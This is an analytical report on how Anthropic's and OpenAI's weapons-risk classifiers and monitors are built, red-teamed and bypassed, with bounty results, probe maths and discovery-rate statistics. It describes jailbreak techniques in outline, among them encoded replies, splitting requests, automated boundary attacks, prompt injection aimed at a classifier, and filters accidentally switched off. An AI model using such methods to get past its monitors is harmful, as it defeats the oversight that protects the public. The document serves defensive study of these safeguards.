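3. A model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and wrote new ones. This is automated red-teaming, where red-teaming means authorised attempts to break a system in order to find its weaknesses.
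4. The developers added a pool of ordinary harmless prompts and replies, which they had collected from contractors.

The second step supplies the fixed sample of alterations. The third comes closer to the inner maximum because it looks for new attacks, but it starts from known methods. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the classifiers generally caught more attacks when Sharma and colleagues used more kinds of alteration, more training data or a larger model.

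The training data for the first prototype included altered harmless texts as well as altered harmful ones. Without the harmless ones, a classifier could learn to treat all enciphered text as dangerous, as Granite Guardian did with one cipher. Anthropic deliberately introduced one such bias by training the prompt classifier to block any attempt to agree on a code that would make the reply unreadable on its own, whatever the code was for.

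The first version had two classifiers. One read the prompt, and the other read the reply as Claude wrote it, estimating after every token how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed the threshold, the system stopped the reply. Users didn't have to wait for a check of the finished text, but the classifier often had to score a reply before the harmful part appeared.

### What the first version withstood

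The first version's reputation comes from tests of two quite different sets of classifiers. The first set was a prototype built from a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To test it, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 active participants and estimated their total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The phrase "over 3,000 hours" comes from this estimate.

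None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. No participant's combined reports contained answers to more than six questions in detail similar to the unguarded model's.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A chatbot that refused so often would not be commercially viable, so the thousands of hours of red-teaming are weak evidence about the robustness of any system people would use.

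The grading also had a weakness. A language model compared each reply with a checklist of facts drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and the most successful participants often exploited the checklist instead of defeating the classifiers. Some reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others got replies so long that they matched many items on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring replies were much less useful than their scores suggest. Results also depended on the question, with participants succeeding on the hardest in only four reports and on the easiest in more than 30.

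Anthropic then built a usable system from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of allowed content, new thresholds and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* post (2025) reports a test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, in which the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless chemistry questions increased more noticeably. The jailbreaks were all chosen before the test, so no attacker could adapt after a failed attempt.

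Attackers got better during the public challenge of February 2025. For a week, anyone could try to get a Claude model guarded by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent an estimated combined 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

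The rules helped the attackers in two ways. An automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a real weapon would have to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have fixed them.

### Reading the reply together with the prompt

The output classifier received replies without their prompts, so it missed replies in which innocent words stood for dangerous ones under a code set up in the prompt. As with consent and authorisation, the reply alone lacks the information needed to label it, but here the operator already has that information in the prompt.

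An attacker could get past the classifier that read prompts by breaking a request into pieces that each looked harmless and having Claude put them together.

Such disguises make Claude's answers worse, by widely varying amounts. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

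Cunningham and colleagues' remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the reply together. It scores the prompt first, then rescores the growing exchange every few tokens as Claude writes, so it can detect when individually harmless pieces become harmful together. It needed no special training because the existing prompt classifier worked well when it was given the reply too.

Anthropic tested each design with a new round of paid red-teaming on eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The vulnerability discovery rate, the number of such attacks per thousand queries, was 0.0187 for the separate classifiers (13 in 695,000 queries) and 0.0089 for the exchange classifier (2 in 226,000). The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the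 separate classifiers because a larger model had to process the replies.

### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best available classifier on all of them wastes money. In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. OpenAI's monitor for biological risks also begins with a cheap filter, but it filters by topic, whereas Anthropic's detects harm and jailbreaks.

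If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is the compute the second stage uses, the average was therefore about 0.33c₂ + 0.10c₂ = 0.43c₂, less than half of what running the second stage on all traffic would use. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that average, so any further large saving had to come from the first stage.

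A cascade refuses a harmless request only if both stages misjudge it, but it lets a harmful reply through if either stage does, because the second stage receives only what the first one flags. It therefore makes sense to give the first stage a low threshold, since the many false alarms this produces lead only to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

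### A probe on the model's own activations

For each token it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. The final system's first stage reads Claude's activations directly, with a linear probe. The probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t stands for the activations at token t from all the layers, W for the weights and b for a constant. The second line turns the sum z_t, called a logit, into p_t, an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a logit of 3 gives about 95%.

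The probe adds almost no computation, because it uses activations that Claude has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open model Gemma 3. A probe on all the layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe took two adjustments. The first was smoothing. An odd word can push the logit up for a moment, and since one flag is enough to stop a reply, a momentary spike would cause a false alarm. The probe therefore learns from an average over the last M tokens, with M = 16:

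z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which has much the same effect and needs only one stored number.

The second adjustment dealt with the labels. Each training label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and another exchange with the same opening may stay harmless to the end. Standard training would penalise the probe for calling such an opening harmless whenever something harmful came later. Cunningham and colleagues gave each token a weight that depends on how alarmed the probe is at that point:

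w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

loss = Σ_t w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability. The constant τ, here 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the most alarming tokens.

For example, three tokens with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3 get weights of about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, labeling the first two tokens harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's loss. If the exchange is harmless, the confident mistake on the third token makes up nearly the whole loss, and training strongly discourages it.

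Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it, slightly more than against a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse when the smoothing or the weighting was removed, or when it used fewer layers. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, and the people who ask such questions are the users a weapons filter is most likely to inconvenience.

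The probe was most useful when combined with another classifier. Combining several guard models had worked little better than using one on the human-labelled replies discussed earlier, because the models made the same mistakes. But the rankings of the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, so averaging the two caught clearly more attacks than either did alone. The measured gain is probably slightly too high, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixing weight for each pair on the same data they used to measure it.

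Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) also says that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. That may be true, but the 7,000 exchanges can't confirm or refute it because they are a fixed collection, and none came from an attacker trying to fool the probe.

### The combined system

In the final system the probe reads every exchange as Claude writes it. When its score passes a first threshold, the exchange also goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

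z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a logit of 2 (88% likely to be harmful) and the classifier gives −3 (5%), the combined logit is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, or about 44%. The classifier can therefore correct a false alarm from the probe, although the probe has slightly more weight. To get a harmful reply through, an attacker must either keep the probe from escalating it or bring the combined score below the final threshold.

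Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which recorded what the classifiers would have done. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula gives about 0.055c₂, an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43c₂, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. On Claude Opus 4 traffic, the whole system would increase compute by about 1%.

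The table compares the four designs, with cost shown relative to the separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues give no margins of error for the discovery rates, so the 95% intervals here are calculated from the number of vulnerabilities, which is assumed to follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events.

| Design | Vulnerabilities and queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
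|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less compute, but its improvement in refusals is smaller than the headline figure suggests. Anthropic describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in January 2025. That older figure represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, which refused 0.073% of real traffic, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses more than the two designs before it.

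According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), flagged requests to the later model Claude Fable 5 go to a less capable model instead of being refused.

### How much the discovery rates prove

Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust they evaluated, and its discovery rate is the lowest of the four. But that rate is based on a single vulnerability. When a test finds one rare event, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6. Over 198,000 queries, that is 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which overlaps most of the range for the separate classifiers.

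Two systems can differ in robustness even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is fairer. Testing found 14 vulnerabilities across the separate classifiers and the final system, and the final system received 22% of the queries. If the two were equally robust, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the final system's test, and the chance of one or none turning up there would be about 15%. This suggests an improvement, but most scientists would want stronger evidence before claiming one.

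There is hardly any evidence that the final system is more robust than the two-stage cascade. By the same calculation, if the two were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about half the time.

The evidence for reading the prompt and reply together is stronger. The three designs that do so had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the design that doesn't. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about 4% of the time.

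The failure to find a universal jailbreak for the final system is also weak evidence of its robustness. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers, meaning attacks that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail. At that rate, they would have found an average of 1.1 in 198,000 queries, and none about a third of the time.

None of these calculations accounts for the differences between the four tests. The protected model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and their checklists to practise on, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those changes should have made the later systems easier to break, so their low rates may understate the progress. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that worked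 on fewer questions, and some participants may have stopped reporting those.

A rate based on queries is also a flawed measure because it counts 1,000 careless attempts the same as 1,000 careful ones. Hours better reflect the effort an attack takes, and by that measure the final system looks less robust. The person who found its one vulnerability estimated that it took 30 hours, which is longer than the quickest discovery against any of the other designs but less than a working week.

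### Attackers outside the bounty programme

Participants in the bounty for the two-stage cascade found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Some outside testers also have better access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave red-teamers from the US and UK governments the classifiers' scores. It credits the long collaboration with uncovering more complex weaknesses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's August 2026 disclosures that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

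*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies and colleagues, 2026) showed that a fully automated attack can produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers without access to the classifiers' scores, based only on whether the system blocked each attempt.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the result before publication. Anthropic knew of no earlier automated attack of this kind that had worked against its classifiers, and it agreed that the jailbreak would have counted as universal under the rules of its bounty programme. It has since built defences against this attack. UK AISI says the target was the system that had withstood 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, which is the first version's record, and doesn't claim to have beaten the system with the probe.

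UK AISI notes in Anthropic's favour that the attack took months of research to develop, whereas Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people. It also notes that the testers used accounts exempt from bans. Because the attack sets off a great many flags along the way, UK AISI recommends monitoring that looks for patterns across many exchanges.

In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic said in its first Risk Report that it had scaled back a related plan to re-examine past traffic with slower, more accurate classifiers and so discover jailbreaks in use. It had not found the results actionable enough to make this a priority.

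That report also gives the best public account of how the classifiers had performed in deployment. Since May 2025, Anthropic had not learned of any universal jailbreak that an ordinary internet search would find. It had earlier predicted that an effective one would be in circulation on at most one day in every five to ten. Some universal jailbreaks had been found privately by outside testers and by Anthropic's bounty programme, which by then paid up to $45,000 and averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of these jailbreaks, though more slowly than it had hoped.

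The lack of publicly known jailbreaks is encouraging, but people who intend to use one have good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic's contractors look for jailbreaks on criminal forums and had found none, but the company concedes that they may not have got into the right places.

Human bounty hunters may soon matter less as a measure of classifier robustness. Anthropic compared its own automated red-teaming system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of production classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

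The comparison doesn't show how much harmful detail either side extracted, so it isn't evidence that the newer classifiers are weak. But it does mean that a low discovery rate among human participants is weak evidence of how an attacker with a similar tool would do. Anthropic can now search for weaknesses much faster than the bounties did and turn what it finds into training data, which would bring its training closer to the inner maximum of the formula.

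### Ways around the classifiers

During the first bounty programme, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software fault that kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. Cunningham and colleagues later listed reliable infrastructure among the requirements for security, because such faults can work as jailbreaks even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

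The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a much larger gap, drawing on Anthropic's August Risk Report. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking on the separate platform used by contractors who rate Claude's answers. It had also switched off the logging of flags, so nothing drew attention to the problem. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

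Anthropic then had one of its models review everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The company nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were other undetected gaps of the same kind.

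Anthropic deliberately gives some other users access to Claude without the classifiers. An exchange doesn't show whether a biologist has a legitimate reason to ask about a pathogen, so Anthropic vets organisations and exempts approved people. In February 2026, one large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them, not counting government users with security clearances. Since November 2025, large organisations have had to obtain exemptions for the individual employees who need them. Before that, one approval covered the whole organisation. The exemptions spare researchers many false alarms, but anyone who steals an exempt user's access key can use Claude without the classifiers, so Anthropic monitors for leaked keys.

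## OpenAI's monitors and classifiers that read a written policy

OpenAI's monitors for biological, chemical and cyber risks leave the final decision to a reasoning model, a language model that writes out its thinking before it answers. In October 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models of a similar kind that read the operator's policy each time they label a text. Anthropic's classifiers instead learn the company's constitution from training data, so when Anthropic changes the list of forbidden content, it has to generate new examples and train the classifiers again.

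### Topic first, then policy

OpenAI added an early reasoning monitor to its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, the monitor detected prompts about dangerous biological or chemical materials and instructed the models to withhold advice on them. OpenAI describes a later version in the system cards (safety reports) for GPT-5.6 (July 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). This version works in two tiers and also checks the models' replies.

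The first tier is a fast classifier that decides only whether a conversation concerns one of the monitored subjects. It doesn't judge harm, so a student's question about viruses and a request for help with growing a dangerous one may both go on to the second tier. On the larger models, several of these topic classifiers run in parallel, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second tier. Some read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does.

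The second tier is a reasoning model that OpenAI calls the safety reasoner. It decides which category in OpenAI's list of threats, if any, a reply falls under, and blocks the reply if that category counts as high risk. OpenAI also uses it to block some help that the main model isn't trained to refuse, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

For higher-risk uses, another set of activation classifiers looks for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. If they detect any, the reply pauses while a separate check runs. The reply resumes if that check finds no harm, so a false alarm from these classifiers briefly delays the answer rather than blocking it.

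Splitting the work this way lets OpenAI change which biology content it allows without changing the topic classifier. Whether a reply is allowed often depends on how detailed it is. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI explains that a model can often answer a dual-use question (one with both peaceful and harmful uses) safely in general terms, while a sufficiently detailed answer to the same question could help someone do harm. A classifier that recognises only the topic can't distinguish between those two answers.

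### Recall, but few false-alarm rates

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the recall of the two tiers working together:

| What the monitor labelled | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Replies | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The test examples were deliberately difficult. They included borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked them. Recall could well be higher on ordinary harmful requests, and could be much lower against someone trying to evade the monitor.

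OpenAI doesn't report separate figures for the two tiers. But the system catches an example only if both tiers flag it, so each tier must have flagged at least 94.8% of the biology examples that reached it.

OpenAI doesn't define "overall" either. It most likely counts a conversation as caught if the monitor flags the prompt or the reply, because the overall figure is higher than the other two and so can't be their average. If so, the two checks tend to miss the same conversations. In biology, the monitor missed 12.3% of prompts and 10.3% of replies. If those misses were independent, about 1.3% of conversations would escape both checks, but 5.2% did. In cybersecurity, about 5% would escape both if the misses were independent, but 19.4% did. Checking the prompt as well as the reply raised the share of conversations caught there by less than one percentage point.

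More importantly, the published results include no false-alarm rate for either tier or for the whole monitor. A monitor could reach 100% recall by blocking every question about biology. Without the false-alarm rate, nobody outside OpenAI can work out the monitor's precision or how much it inconveniences biologists.

AI Lazy News' *OpenAI's latest AI models have a new safeguard to prevent biorisks*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, gives a 2025 figure of 98.7% for how often the o3 and o4-mini monitor blocked dangerous prompts in tests. The lower figures for GPT-5.6 come from different testing, so they don't show that the monitors got worse.

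OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the closest thing to a false-alarm rate, from a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. A version of the model with its safeguards on refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. It also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, so the share of those requests it answered fell by about half.

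Those percentages include the main model's own refusals, and a jury of models also counted replies that avoided the question, so the monitor's share of the 4.7% is unknown. The percentages also can't be compared with Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, which covers all traffic, most of it unrelated to weapons.

### How the monitor held up under attack

OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6 and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under this jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0% under the jailbreak, and 0% after OpenAI added further defences.

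The drop from 83% to 10% is good evidence that blocking can stop most of what gets past the main model. The final result of zero is weaker evidence because OpenAI built the extra defences after seeing that attack.

UK AISI's testers had unusually good access to the same system. They could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and see the classifiers' labels in real time. They found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and these appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected that more testing would reveal similar ones. Ordinary attackers see far less, so these times don't show how long a real attack would take. The results suggest that the monitor's robustness depends partly on keeping its policy and reasoning secret.

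Results for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, were better. Four private red-teaming companies, which could see blocking decisions at different stages, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches that produced help with exploits, and it added defences against them.

### Making the policy an input

An ordinary classifier learns its policy from labelled examples. With θ for the trained parameters, as before, its label for a text x is

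label = f_θ(x).

The policy is hidden in θ, so changing it means retraining. A classifier of the other kind takes the written policy P as a second input and returns its reasons with the label:

(label, reasons) = g_θ(x, P).

With the gpt-oss-safeguard models, the developer can edit the policy P without changing the weights θ. OpenAI made these models by further training gpt-oss, its open general-purpose reasoning models. The larger has 117 billion parameters, of which it uses 5.1 billion for each token, and OpenAI says it fits on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and responds faster.

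Llama Guard also takes a list of categories as input, but Alloula and colleagues found that safety judges seldom change a verdict when the definition of safety changes. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to reason from the policy it receives. Instead of writing their own policies, developers can adapt a set of prompts that OpenAI has published on teenage safety, which covers subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay.

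### Multi-policy accuracy

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the two models by giving them several policies at once. It counted a text as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under every policy, and OpenAI calls the share of correct texts multi-policy accuracy. The report also measured F1 on OpenAI's public 2022 moderation dataset and on ToxicChat, a public collection of users' messages to an open-source chatbot.

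| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A model can have a multi-policy accuracy as low as 46.3% even if most of its labels are right, because a text counts as correct only if its labels under all the policies are right. Suppose a model labels ten texts under five policies, which makes 50 labels, and gets five labels wrong. Its accuracy per label is 90%. If the five mistakes fall on five different texts, its multi-policy accuracy is 50%. If all five fall on the same text, its multi-policy accuracy is 90%.

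With k policies and an average error rate of e per label, multi-policy accuracy lies between 1 − ke and 1 − e. It falls quickly as the number of policies grows, unless the errors tend to fall on the same inputs. If each label independently had a 90% chance of being right, multi-policy accuracy would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, with five policies and 35% with ten.

OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies or the accuracy per label, so readers can't work out per-label accuracy from the multi-policy scores. With five policies, a multi-policy accuracy of 46.3% would fit any average accuracy per label from 46.3% to 89.3%. The measure also counts misses and false alarms equally, and it is stricter than many real policy rules, where a wrong label often leaves the decision unchanged.

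The scores are more useful for comparing models on the same test. Training on policies clearly helped, since both safeguard models beat the gpt-oss models they came from by more than 11 percentage points. OpenAI found it especially surprising that they also beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger model. But the smaller safeguard model beat it by only 0.4 points, and OpenAI gives neither the number of texts nor a margin of error, so that result could easily be chance.

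On the public collections, where each test used a single set of rules, the safeguard models beat gpt-oss by only about 3 or 4 points. Qwen3Guard-8B, which learned its policy in training, scored 81.3 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark in its more permissive mode, compared with 82.9 for the safeguard models. Reading a written policy seems to add little accuracy when a trained classifier's standard already fits the task.

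### What a developer gains and gives up

The main advantage of using a written policy is that it can be changed quickly. A platform that wants to ban a new kind of content can write a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of examples. OpenAI's announcement recommends the models where a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier, where the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or where label quality matters more than speed.

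OpenAI found that dedicated classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests that training one may be worth the time for complex risks.

Evidence for the flexibility itself is limited. A direct test would label the same texts under two versions of a policy and check whether only the right labels change. OpenAI's report doesn't include such a test, nor does it measure how much the labels shift when someone rewords a policy without changing its meaning. OpenAI used its internal policies for the moderation dataset, adapting one of them, and wrote a short prompt by hand for ToxicChat. The scores therefore reflect both the model and the specific policy text, and a developer with a vaguer policy might get worse results.

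Second, a reviewer can read the model's reasons. If the model labels a chemistry lesson as weapons advice because it misread a clause in the policy, the reviewer can find the clause and fix it. An ordinary classifier outputs only a score, such as 0.83, so the reviewer can't tell what to correct.

OpenAI warns that the model's reasons for a label can contain invented material, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to apply. A reviewer who checks only whether the reasons sound sensible could approve a wrong label. It is safer to judge the text against the policy before reading the model's reasons.

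The most obvious disadvantages are the compute and time the model needs to process the policy and write out its reasoning for every text. OpenAI says this makes the model hard to use on everything a platform carries. In its own products, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what the Safety Reasoner checks. In some cases it also runs the Safety Reasoner in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait but may see harmful content before the system steps in.

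#### Instructions hidden in the text

A language model used as a classifier can be vulnerable to the same tricks as the model it judges. For example, an attacker could use prompt injection to get the main model to include a sentence in its reply telling the classifier to approve it.

OpenAI didn't test this attack on labels, but it ran related tests in which a user tried to override a higher-ranking instruction. The larger safeguard model did worse than its gpt-oss counterpart on four of the six tests, and the smaller one did worse on all six. In one test, a developer told the model never to output a certain phrase, and a user tried to trick it into outputting it. The smaller safeguard model resisted 43.9% of the time, compared with 66.1% for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI doesn't know why its safeguard models tend to do worse.

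OpenAI considers such weaknesses less important in these models because it recommends them only for internal use, where users don't talk to them directly. That is only partly reassuring, because a classifier reads text that users have written or influenced, and an attacker can reach it through that text.

#### Failing together

The main model and the monitor would be very effective together if they made mistakes independently. In separate biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unsafe answer to 5.7% of the most severe prompts, and the monitor missed 5.2% of its examples. Independent failures at those rates would let through about 0.3% of harmful requests, compared with about 5% if the monitor missed exactly the requests that the model got wrong.

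OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to keep them from failing on the same requests. The automated attack on CyberGym suggests some success, because the safeguards stopped most of what the model would have done. But UK AISI's jailbreaks got past both. OpenAI doesn't report how often both layers fail on the same request, and we would need that number to choose between 0.3% and 5%.

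A separate monitor is useful even when the main model improves overall, because the model's refusals can weaken between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's biology prompts. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also saw resistance to jailbreaks fall in the GPT-6.2 models of November 2026 and adjusted what those models refuse.

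### What happens after a flag

Blocking a reply doesn't necessarily end the matter. When an account reaches a set level of risk in the monitors, OpenAI may pass it to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person. Reviewers look for patterns such as repeated attempts to get practical help with something forbidden. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI lists these possible consequences:

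- extra monitoring of the account
- stricter blocking
- a prompt to apply for one of its programmes for vetted users
- loss of access to the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities
- suspension or a ban, in more serious cases

The milder steps make sense given how low precision can be for rare attributes, but their drawbacks are harder to see than those of a ban. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to follow a second, more cautious set of limits for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. In cybersecurity, these limits rule out most of the dual-use help that other users can get. A researcher whom the monitor wrongly flagged could keep their account but find the model much less useful, perhaps without realising why.

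When a business builds a product on OpenAI's models, one user's behaviour can count against everyone who uses that product. The business can attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can act against only the user responsible.

OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. Neither card's enforcement section gives error rates for this stage. The sections also don't report how many accounts were reviewed or banned, how many flags human reviewers rejected, or how many bans OpenAI later reversed, and they don't describe a way to appeal.

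OpenAI's stated remedy is to give vetted users more access in advance. Organisations can apply for access to higher-risk biology, and security professionals can verify their identity for cyber work. Defenders legitimately write proof-of-concept exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing one with its standard safeguards, and 92% with the access level called Daybreak Blue. Much of that gap probably reflects whether the user is authorised, which a classifier can't tell from the exploit itself. OpenAI still monitors vetted users and blocks some of the most dangerous help for them too.

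## Claude Fable 5: a government order over a classifier bypass

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rarely writes exploits for ordinary users but usually will for vetted ones. Anthropic had made a similar distinction between users three months earlier. On 9 June 2026 it released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners that defend important software. Fable had extra classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to both forms, after researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass the classifiers.

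Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so Fable's safety depends heavily on its classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both describes a test in which models tried to turn Firefox crashes into working exploits. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Someone who fully defeated Fable's classifiers could therefore get far more help with hacking than from the fallback model.

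### The classifiers at launch

Fable's cyber safeguard has the same two stages as the system Anthropic tested on Sonnet 4.5, a probe on the model's activations followed by a separate language model. On a set of exploit-writing tasks, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. This suggests that the model often did part of the work before the task's purpose became clear.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could backtrack and try another approach each time it was blocked. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Each model had its usual safeguards.

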